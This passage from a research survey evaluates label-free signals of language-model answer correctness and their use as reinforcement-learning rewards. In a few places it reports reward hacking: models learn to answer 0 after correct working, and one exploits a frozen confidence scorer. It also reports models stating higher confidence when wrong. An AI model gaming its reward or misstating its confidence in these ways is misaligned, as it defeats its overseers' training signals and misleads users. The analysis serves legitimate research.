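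Averaged over five models, Circe's AUROC was 0.774 on mathematics, 0.699 on reasoning and 0.659 on knowledge, three to seven points above the best competing method on each. Most of its improvement over CoE came from combining two older signals, path geometry and token confidence, rather than from adding the alignment signal. Averaged over six benchmarks, path geometry alone scored 0.662, path geometry with token confidence scored 0.697, and all three signals together scored 0.718.

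Circe is also not fully label-free. Miao and colleagues used a fifth of each benchmark's questions, with their correct answers, to choose among 5,151 combinations of weights. They kept the one that beat the strongest competing method in the most comparisons. The best weights differed sharply by task. Alignment received 76% of the weight on knowledge questions but only 7% on reasoning, where path geometry received 88%. They accurately call the method training-free because they fitted no classifier, but someone with a new kind of task and no labels wouldn't know which weights to use.

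Circe scored 0.832 with Llama3-8B on a mixture of two benchmarks, GSM8K and the much harder TheoremQA. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a score that only distinguishes between the two benchmarks can do well on such a mixture. Asking Llama3-8B whether its answer was correct gave an AUROC of 0.793 on the mixture, but averaged 0.442 on the mathematics benchmarks and 0.500 on the reasoning ones.

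Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, argue that averaging over all the tokens, as CoE does, hides what happens during a long chain of thought. Their score, StALT, measures how much the activations change from one token to the next. It gives more weight to the layers that change a token's activations most:

$$s_t=\sum_{l}w_{t,l}\,\lVert h_t^{l}-h_{t-1}^{l}\rVert,\qquad w_{t,l}\propto e^{\lVert h_t^{l}-h_t^{l-1}\rVert}.$$

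Here h_t^l is the activation of token t at layer l, and the weights w for each token sum to 1. StALT is the average of s_t over every token after the first. In practice the weights are so uneven that one layer per token determines the score. For all five reasoning models on MATH-500, using only the layer with the largest change gave the same AUROC as using all layers, to three decimal places.

The table compares StALT with CoE-R and with a rule that favors shorter responses. The first three models in the table write a long chain of thought before answering, and the last two do not.

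| Model | MATH-500: StALT | MATH-500: shorter | MATH-500: CoE-R | GPQA: StALT | GPQA: shorter | GPQA: CoE-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

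StALT predicted correctness well on the Qwen3 models, where Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern, but it was close to chance on the two models without long reasoning. Response length predicted correctness about as well as StALT on Qwen3 and better on gpt-oss-20b. StALT still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B responses of similar length, so it measures more than length, but Furuya and Tanimura report that check for only one model on one benchmark.

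The results for CoE are more worrying because mathematics had been its best task, yet it ranked MATH-500 answers backwards on Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.29. Too much averaging can't fully explain this, because losing the signal would only bring the AUROC towards 0.5. Long reasoning can't fully explain it either, because CoE-R scored 0.72 on SmolLM3-3B, which is also a reasoning model. Whether a higher CoE score indicates a correct or an incorrect answer seems to depend on the model, and finding out which requires labels.

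### Learning the signal from labelled answers

A linear probe avoids this problem by learning the direction from answers that researchers have already marked. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. Once trained, it can score new answers without labels.

In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) use labels more simply. At every layer, they subtract the activations at the start of a response's reasoning from those at the end. They average these differences over 10,000 correct responses to get one reference point, and over 10,000 incorrect responses to get another. They classify a new response as correct if its difference is closer to the first point. They call the method training-free too, but it depends on 20,000 labeled responses.

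With a majority vote over 64 samples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model Nemotron answered 56.7% of AIME 2024 questions correctly. When Liang and colleagues limited the vote to the 16 samples closest to the "correct" point, accuracy rose to 70.0%, a gain of four questions out of 30. The reference points came from other mathematics problems, including older AIME questions. On GPQA, filtering with the same points raised the accuracy of a stronger model, Polaris-4B, from 56.6% to 59.6% but left Nemotron's unchanged at 44.4%.

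Clue's accuracy on individual answers should be compared with that of giving every answer the same verdict. Clue judged 81.1% of Polaris-4B's AIME 2024 samples correctly, but 79.2% of the samples were right, so calling every sample right would have been almost as accurate. Outside mathematics, Liang and colleagues built new reference points for a mixed set of questions on subjects such as law, finance and physics. Clue's verdicts on Nemotron's answers were 60.4% accurate, but about 68% of the answers fell into one class, so always choosing that class would have been more accurate. The distances might still rank answers better than chance, but the cut-off between right and wrong was poor.

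Liang and colleagues also found that Clue helped models trained by reinforcement learning more than models trained to imitate worked solutions. They suggest this is because imitation gives a model no examples of wrong answers. However, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs above 0.8 on mathematics for probes trained on several imitation-trained models. It seems more likely that these models do encode correctness, but in a direction that a plain distance measure doesn't detect.

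### Does the signal transfer?

Zhang and colleagues split each chain of thought wherever the model tried a new approach, and trained a small probe to predict whether the answer reached at that point was right. They then tested the probe on other benchmarks. The table gives AUROCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
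|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. They did poorly on the logic puzzles, but even a probe trained on those puzzles reached only 0.67, so part of the weakness comes from the task, not the transfer. The probes' rankings transferred better than their predicted probabilities. On AIME, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy was 0.25 or more for the transferred probes, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME.

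*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) searched a model's activations, before it had written anything, for a single direction that separates the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. A direction learned from general trivia also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and predicted correctness better than asking the model how confident it was. It did not generalise to mathematical reasoning. One plausible reason is that a model already knows or doesn't know a fact when the question ends, whereas success on a long calculation depends on steps it has not yet taken.

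Changing the benchmark usually changes the subject, the writing style and the way the wrong answers were made together. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated these effects in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 questions from MedQA, a medical exam, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles (textbook, patient, clinical note and casual message). They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models with two to eight billion parameters.

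| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam: MMLU's medical questions | 0.12 |
| Exam: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The probes' performance fell more when the exam changed than when the specialty changed, even though all the questions were medical. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probes had partly learned the structure of the dataset. The gap between the writing-style and exam results may be slightly exaggerated, because for each style they reported the layer that did best on that style's test questions, but for the new exams they kept the layer that had worked best on MedQA. However, they report that many layers gave similar results.

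On this task, the probes also had no clear advantage over the probability the model gave to "Yes" when the researchers asked it whether the answer was correct. They did beat entropy and agreement between samples by 6 to 11 points.

Detectors trained on labels from the wrong task can do worse than methods that use no labels. Miao and colleagues compared two label-trained detectors, ITI and MIND, with label-free methods on Llama3-8B's own answers to TruthfulQA, GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. The trained detectors scored between 0.458 and 0.575, while the label-free CoE and Circe scored above 0.55 on all four benchmarks. ITI was trained on TruthfulQA's ready-made answers and MIND on Wikipedia, so neither was trained on mathematics.

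Miao and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and their results conflict with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.835 for ITI on TruthfulQA, while Miao and colleagues found 0.481 with the same model. Miao and colleagues attribute ITI's low score to testing it on answers the model wrote itself instead of ready-made ones. But CoE-R, which isn't trained on either kind of answer, also fell from 0.722 to 0.572, so the two set-ups must differ in other ways. Neither comparison included a probe trained on related mathematics problems, which the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest would have been a much stronger competitor.

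### Detecting an error and fixing it

A reliable detector would be most valuable if it helped the model correct itself. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested this on two- to four-step arithmetic problems. They replaced the model's answer to one step with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large, and let the model continue. Their probes separated the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models.

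The same probes were near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Models sometimes recover from a bad intermediate result, and the probes could detect the planted error but not predict whether the model would recover. The models' outputs were even less useful. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models gave almost only very high or very low scores, and their answers were wrong about equally often in either case. In Qwen3-4B with chain of thought turned on, entropy tended to be lower when the problem contained an error, so its token probabilities suggested more confidence.

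The probes may have achieved near-perfect detection partly by picking up features of the altered text, such as unusually large numbers. Most of the signal was already present after the first layer, which seems early for a check of the arithmetic. Goel and colleagues did find that a probe could detect a type of error left out of its training, but the errors were planted, and a model's own mistakes may look different.

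They then tried three ways of acting on the probe's warning:

- Reprompting tells the model to recheck its work before it continues.
- Replacing makes the model redo the previous step and uses the new result.
- Branching samples several versions of the next step and keeps the one that the probe rates least like an error.

The first two made correct answers wrong about as often as they made wrong answers correct. Branching did better overall, and on Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four wrong answers without making any correct ones wrong, but four is too few to establish that it is safe. A warning indicates that something is probably wrong but not what the right value is, and a model that could easily work out the right value might have recovered without the warning.

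The signal seems more dependable when used to choose between existing answers or to decide when to stop. Clue's gain on AIME came from choosing among samples, some of which were already right. Zhang and colleagues stopped the chain of thought once their probe assigned high confidence to an intermediate answer, which cut tokens by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. Stopping early did not correct any answers the model would otherwise have got wrong.

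### Activations as a training reward

Furuya and Tanimura suggest that their signal could serve as a label-free reward for reinforcement learning, but they did not train a model with it. Several of the results above point to likely problems with this use.

GRPO compares samples for the same question, so a useful reward has to distinguish between those samples. Most of the AUROCs in this section compare answers to different questions, and a score could get a high AUROC just by tracking how easy each question is. The direction found by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues depends only on the question, so every sample would get the same reward and every advantage would be zero. Clue was tested on ranking samples for the same question, with mixed results. Its top-ranked sample was right more often than an average sample for Nemotron on AIME 2024 (66.7% against 45.0%), but less often for Polaris-4B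 on GPQA (52.5% against 55.2%).

A reward must also stay positively correlated with correctness as the model changes. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions, its accuracy on those problems rose slightly while its StALT score fell steadily, so a StALT reward would have worked against the improvement. CoE-R would be worse for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, because it favours wrong answers even before any training.

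Finally, StALT rises whenever activations change more from token to token, and we expect a model could learn to produce larger changes without reasoning better. Computing the score on a frozen copy would stop the model from raising it by changing its own activations, but the model could still write text that produces large changes in the copy. Zhao and colleagues' model exploited a frozen confidence scorer in a similar way.

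## Comparisons across task families and models

Most of the studies so far tested one kind of signal on their own choice of models and benchmarks, so their scores are hard to compare. Althoubi computed twelve signals on the same 74,944 samples described earlier. The signals fall into six families: agreement between samples, token entropy, log-probability, response length, hedging words such as "maybe" or "wait", and probes, which include asking the model to check its own answer.

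### Weighting votes by confidence

If confidence tracks correctness, giving confident samples more weight should improve the vote. In the eight-sample example, the answer 7 had three votes and the true answer, 12, had two. A weighted vote would pick 12 if the samples that answered 12 had, on average, more than 1.5 times the weight of those that answered 7.

Althoubi tried seven weighting methods. Six each used one signal from a different family, and the seventh combined all six signals after being fitted on labelled MATH-500 answers. Applying each method to eight model configurations and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote over the same eight samples. Even if weighting made no difference, about 14 of these would be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance. Althoubi therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as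 the number of tests grows. Only five comparisons reached p < 0.05 before the correction, and none showed a significant improvement over plain voting after it.

The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of 65,576 decisions. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the rest of those cases, weighting raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points overall. The individual tests could hardly have detected such a small effect, so the result is good evidence against a large benefit but not against a tiny one. The tests also covered only weighted votes over eight samples, and did not include methods such as Clue that discard low-confidence samples before voting.

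Combining signals did not help much with ranking answers either. Over all five benchmarks, the fitted combination's average AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, the difference was 0.000.

### Signals that change with the benchmark

Token entropy was the least dependable of these signals. In Olmo-3-Think-32B, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, low entropy in the answer's tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.803 on AIME but 0.389 on MATH-500, where wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones.

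Some of this may be noise. The model got 96% of its MATH-500 samples right, so only about 150 were wrong, possibly from as few as 20 questions. But all four Gemma-3 and Olmo-3 models scored below 0.5 on MATH-500, and all four Qwen3 configurations scored between 0.586 and 0.618, which looks more like a difference between model families than chance. Entropy computed over the eight final answers was much steadier, averaging between 0.828 and 0.879 across benchmarks for every model.

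The relationship between an answer's log-probability and its correctness may even reverse when the model reasons. In the fitted combination for Qwen3-8B, the coefficient on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. Althoubi takes the negative coefficient to mean that a more confident answer is more likely to be wrong when reasoning is on. An answer's probability after a chain of thought mostly reflects the reasoning before it.

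The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Each coefficient measures what log-probability adds once the other five signals are known, so it can be negative even if confident answers are more often right overall. Each also comes from a single fit with no error range. The sign did not reverse in Qwen3-32B, where the coefficient was negative with reasoning off (−0.080) and on (−0.379).

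### Response length

Shorter responses are more likely to be right, at least in mathematics. In Althoubi's data, response length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. On MATH-500, the average was 0.872 for reasoning configurations and 0.878 for the others, and the highest score, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. These results contrast with earlier work by Devic and colleagues, which linked the usefulness of length to reasoning training.

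Part of the signal comes from cut-off responses, which count as wrong. Olmo-3-Think-32B hit the token limit in 10% of its AIME samples and got 22.5% wrong in total, so cut-off responses could make up almost half of its errors. Cut-offs can't explain Gemma-3-27B's result, since the model hit the limit on fewer than one in a thousand MATH-500 samples. A more likely explanation is that harder problems need longer solutions.

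Althoubi attributes the gap between benchmarks to answer format, but subject could also explain it, because all three open-ended benchmarks were mathematics and neither multiple-choice benchmark was. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on Apple devices, length had an AUROC of 0.680 on GSM8K but only 0.513 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, although both had free-form answers. An open format is therefore not enough to make length a useful signal. Length seems to help when harder questions require more working, which is rarely true of trivia.

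Length can also make other signals look better than they are. Longer responses contain more hedging words, for example. The number of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the part that length explained.

### Adjusting for lucky guesses

Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks also need an adjustment for guessing. In the know-or-guess model described earlier, a signal's AUROC has a ceiling that depends on K, the share of questions the language model knows. For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA, with an accuracy of 0.386 and four options, K is (0.386 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.181 and the ceiling is 0.735.

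The last column of the table shows how far agreement got from chance (0.5) towards the ceiling.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Agreement AUROC | Ceiling | Share of the possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | GPQA | 38.6% | 0.605 | 0.735 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | GPQA | 50.8% | 0.735 | 0.838 | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | GPQA | 62.9% | 0.742 | 0.902 | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU-Pro | 73.3% | 0.867 | 0.980 | 76% |
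| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | MMLU-Pro | 76.0% | 0.852 | 0.982 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | MMLU-Pro | 83.3% | 0.723 | 0.989 | 46% |

Gemma's AUROC of 0.605 on GPQA is well below the 0.723 that Qwen3-8B got on MMLU-Pro with reasoning on, but the two are about equal after the adjustment. Gemma still did better on MMLU-Pro than on GPQA after the adjustment. The adjusted values are imprecise, since the 95% interval for Gemma's AUROC on GPQA runs from 0.543 to 0.663, or from 18% to 69% of the possible range.

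The ceiling is also less strict than it looks, because some of a model's errors may be confident mistakes rather than guesses. If so, fewer of its correct answers were lucky, and the true ceiling is higher. This weakens Althoubi's argument that real models would have an even lower ceiling because partial knowledge reduces K.

### Asking the model how sure it is

On factual questions, the best signal depends on the model. In the small TriviaQA study by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC above 0.93 for both DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, while agreement stayed below 0.80. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* reports the opposite order for the Apple model on the same benchmark. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.529, barely above chance, and agreement among five samples did much better. The model reported about 99% confidence on average, which left almost no variation to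 rank its answers by.

The TriviaQA study is too small to support many conclusions. Each model gave fewer than ten wrong answers, so one wrong answer with an unusual score could move an AUROC by more than 0.1. The gap between stated confidence and agreement is probably too large to be only noise, but smaller differences are not informative. For example, asking in a second prompt for the probability that the answer was correct gave an AUROC of 0.920 for DeepSeek, slightly below stated confidence, and 0.959 for Sonnet, slightly above it.

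Meyer and colleagues also asked for confidence in the same answers with two reworded prompts. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8. In another test, on biographies, stated confidence separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.884, but only five of the 88 claims they could check were false.

Stronger models don't always give informative confidence scores. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models the question in its title. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to report higher confidence when they were wrong. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100 across the models, so a score was a better indicator of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right.

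*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 Python coding tasks. All of them overestimated how many they would solve, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

We can infer little about a model's stated confidence from evidence about its token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. Models trained to follow instructions stated higher confidence than base models, and their stated confidence was further from their real accuracy.

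### The model's verdict on its own answer

The results in Phalod's study of self-verification also depend on the model and task. The table gives the AUROC of the model's "True" or "False" verdict under the default prompt, alongside the average and total log-probability of the chosen option's tokens.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC: average | ARC: total | ARC: verdict | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: total | TruthfulQA: verdict |
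|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.2% | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 27.9% | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

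The verdict was the best signal for three of the five models on ARC, but for none on TruthfulQA. The bootstrap intervals for its advantage over the average log-probability were above zero for those three models on ARC, but only for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA. The verdict was clearly worse than the average log-probability for TinyLlama and DeepSeek on TruthfulQA.

How useful the verdict looks depends on the baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC, the verdict beat the average log-probability by 0.33 but the total log-probability by only 0.13, and the total doesn't need a second prompt. If this model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, its error rate would be 36% using the average to measure confidence, 15% using the total and 12% using the verdict. The comparison with the total is approximate, because the average and the total sometimes pick different options and Phalod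 graded each on its own picks.

The weak ARC scores for TinyLlama and DeepSeek provide little evidence about self-verification. Both models were right about 28% of the time, which with four options puts the guessing ceiling at only about 0.57. DeepSeek's model was trained to reason at length, but the test scored each option directly, without letting it reason first. Guessing would bring a score towards 0.5, so it does not explain TinyLlama's 0.363 on TruthfulQA.

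Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested nine ways of scoring answers on TruthfulQA, MMLU and a set of medical exam questions. The best method for GPT-4.1 differed from the best method for Ministral-3-3B, a much smaller open model, on every benchmark. On the medical questions, GPT-4.1 was about twice as accurate as Ministral, but its best AUROC was lower, at 0.670 compared with 0.736.

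Some of these first places are probably due to chance. On MMLU, GPT-4.1's best method scored 0.622 and its second-best 0.620, and picking the highest of nine scores favours methods whose scores were raised by chance. But the gaps between models are often much larger. On TruthfulQA, asking for a verdict on a single answer scored 0.708 with GPT-4.1 and 0.572 with Ministral.

### Training on mathematics, science and graph problems

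The choice of model seems to matter even more when the signal is used as a reward. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on about a thousand questions at a time, using true labels, majority votes or self-certainty. For the vote, they sampled 16 answers to each question and used the first eight for the update.

| Model and training subject | Majority votes | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
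| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Improved and stayed stable | Collapsed after about 200 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science | Improved | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | Reward jumped, then accuracy fell | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | Improved, then collapsed after 500 steps | Collapsed |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | Accuracy fell as the reward rose | Accuracy fell as the reward rose |

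Only the model that Alibaba had trained on extra mathematical text kept its gains from voting. The paper reports no separate result for graph problems with these two rewards. The nearest evidence is the test described earlier, in which Qwen models tolerated far fewer wrong labels on graph problems than on mathematics or science.

At step 846 of the science run, Qwen2.5-3B had learned to answer 0. Rahman and colleagues print two examples. In one, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 g of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Every sample gave the same answer, so each received the full reward. Two examples don't prove that the model answered every question this way, but they match the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw in mathematics, except that here the reasoning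 was still intact.

The choice of training questions may have made voting look worse. Rahman and colleagues used true labels to remove any question that the model got right in all 16 samples or in none. This removed the easy questions, on which a vote is most reliable, as well as the hopeless ones. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, training on only the easiest third of a dataset prevented collapse.

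Training on a different kind of task can also raise MATH-500 scores. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles with true labels, its MATH-500 score rose by 21 points. The model can't have learned much competition mathematics from those puzzles, so this looks like another case of better formatting or of bringing out existing ability.

### Does faithful reasoning predict success?

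Rahman and colleagues argue that training under weak supervision succeeds when a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning its steps logically support the final answer, even if that answer is wrong. They contrast this with diversity, the number of different approaches the model takes to a question. To measure both, they trained models on eight questions with true labels and had other language models judge 16 responses to each question at various points in training.

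In mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached nearly its maximum training reward in 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, yet it improved less on new questions. Its responses were more diverse than Qwen's but much less faithful. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising the answers and attaching reasoning that did not lead to them.

In the other two subjects, faithfulness did not separate the models that generalised from those that did not. Nearly all the correct responses in science were faithful for every model, and Qwen and Llama had similar rates of faithful responses on graph problems. Diversity among only the faithful responses was the measure that matched the results in all three subjects. The paper's slogan that faithfulness matters rather than diversity is therefore too simple.

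Little evidence supports even the combined measure. The comparison involved three models in mathematics, three in science and two on graph problems, so choosing at random would identify the best model in all three subjects about one time in 18. The measurements also come from runs with true labels, so they don't directly show what happens under voting. In the run that answered 0, the model first derived the right value, which suggests that voting can itself make reasoning unfaithful.

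A better test is to change the model before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Majority-vote training then improved the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on full reasoning, but not of the one fine-tuned on solutions alone. The gains were largest when the model had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

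This is good evidence that preparation can turn a failing model into one that benefits from voting. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness is the reason, because fine-tuning on full reasoning also taught the model methods for solving problems. The preparation used labels too, since Rahman and colleagues kept only examples whose final answers were correct.

### Rewards that change places

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained several models on mathematics with self-certainty, entropy and majority-vote rewards, as baselines for their own method. The table shows some of their results as percentage accuracy. DAPO-14k is the English part of the DAPO set, and Open-RS is another set of mathematics problems.

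| Model and training set | Benchmark | Before | Self-certainty | Entropy | Majority vote | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | MATH-500 | 72.4 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 78.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | GSM8K | 27.8 | 77.6 | 80.8 | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Open-RS | CRUXEval | 54.8 | 64.6 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | GSM8K | 26.2 | 71.8 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 89.8 |
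| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO-14k | GSM8K | 26.2 | 44.8 | 82.8 | 64.1 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | GSM8K | 65.7 | 74.9 | 66.2 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | GSM8K | 65.7 | 74.7 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

The first two rows describe the same trained models. Self-certainty beat majority voting on MATH-500 but was well behind it on GSM8K. For Llama, changing the training set from MATH to DAPO-14k put self-certainty ahead of voting on GSM8K. The entropy reward barely helped Llama there but was the best of the three for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO-14k.

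MATH-500 has 500 questions, so a score around 80% has a standard error of almost two points, and the gap between 82.0 and 78.6 could be partly luck. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, and chance in which questions were chosen can't explain its gaps of 14 and 38 points. But the tables don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training, which could add more noise than the choice of questions.

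Large gaps between rewards on GSM8K may have little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4% on competition problems but only 27.8% on GSM8K's grade-school problems. It must have been able to solve many more of the easier problems than its score showed, so much of the later gain probably came from giving answers in a form the grading program could read. Some rewards may have improved the answer format more than others.

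The differences mostly disappeared in test-time training. When *Co-rewarding* trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the 83 AMC test questions, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 49.9% with self-certainty, 48.6% with entropy and 50.9% with voting. One question is worth 1.2 points, so the gaps are too small to rank the three rewards.

Some results also seem to conflict with those of Rahman and colleagues. *Co-rewarding* reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 39.2% to 46.8% on MATH-500 with voting, whereas accuracy fell in Rahman and colleagues' run. The difference is probably partly due to when in training the model was tested. For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, *Co-rewarding*'s main results for the three baseline rewards are the same as the scores that its appendix labels "before training collapse". After collapse, the model scored 2.8% on MATH-500 with each of the three rewards.

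| Reward | LiveCodeBench, before → after collapse | CRUXEval, before → after | MMLU-Pro, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 25.9 → 14.2 | 50.1 → 8.1 | 48.8 → 29.7 |
| Entropy | 26.4 → 18.6 | 50.8 → 31.8 | 50.2 → 28.1 |
| Majority vote | 26.2 → 24.4 | 53.0 → 52.8 | 51.1 → 50.2 |

The vote-trained model collapsed on mathematics but lost little on other benchmarks. This fits an example in which it correctly works out that 109 + 33 = 142, then gives 0 as its answer. It had learned to put a fixed answer in the box that the reward checked, and the other benchmarks did not use that box. Someone who watched only coding scores could miss this kind of collapse. The confidence rewards instead taught models to repeat themselves, which spoils any task.

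Training on mathematics can also damage other abilities, even when all the rewards are correct. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 57.3% to 48.0% after training on MATH with labels chosen by vote, and to 47.5% with true labels. With self-certainty as the reward, it fell only 2.4 points.

### Task families against signals

The table below summarises these comparisons and those from earlier sections. For the five signals used at fixed weights, "supported" means that the reported AUROCs were above 0.55, or that agreement otherwise clearly tracked accuracy, and "contradicted" means that the signal was near or below chance. For training, "supported" means that accuracy rose, and "contradicted" means that it fell or collapsed. "Mixed" means that the result depended on the model or set-up, and "untested" means that none of the studies discussed here gives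 a specific result. The activations column covers only label-free methods.

| Task family | Agreement | Token probability | Length | Stated confidence or verdict | Activations | Training on votes | Training on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics | Supported | Mixed | Supported | Contradicted | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Science questions | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Contradicted |
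| Factual knowledge | Supported | Supported | Contradicted | Mixed | Supported | Supported | Untested |
| Common misconceptions | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Supported | Untested | Untested |
| Code | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Mixed |
| Long-form answers | Untested | Untested | Untested | Supported | Untested | Mixed | Untested |
| Graph problems | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

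Several of these entries rest on very little evidence. The "supported" entry for stated confidence on long-form answers comes from the five false claims in biographies, and the one for training on factual knowledge comes from one Llama model on medical multiple-choice questions. The "contradicted" entry for length on factual knowledge comes from one Apple model. The results for training on code all come from models trained on mathematics and then tested on code. For science, the small TTRL changes on GPQA count as mixed, but most could be noise.

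No study tested the same models across the whole table, so a difference between two rows may come from the models rather than the tasks. For example, stated confidence looks useless in mathematics, but that evidence comes from small models, while its best results on factual questions come from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Nearly all the training results come from Qwen and Llama models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the Qwen results are also subject to the problems of formatting and leaked test questions.

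Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Jerge and Evans (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, tested several methods that call an unchanged model repeatedly and combine the results. Methods that substantially improved weaker models often didn't improve better ones. Outside researchers also can't see the activations of closed models, and often can't see their token probabilities, so only the companies that run the strongest systems can fill in most of the columns for them.

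## Repairs and what they leave unfixed

Researchers have proposed many label-free changes to TTRL. Some deal with weak or split votes, and some with answers that depend on how a question is worded. Others try to slow collapse or to find correct answers that lost the vote. The hardest case for all of them is a wrong answer that the model gives in most samples, however often it votes and however the question is worded.

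### Weak and split votes

Under GRPO, a narrow win can have a large effect. If a share f of the samples gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each rewarded sample has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

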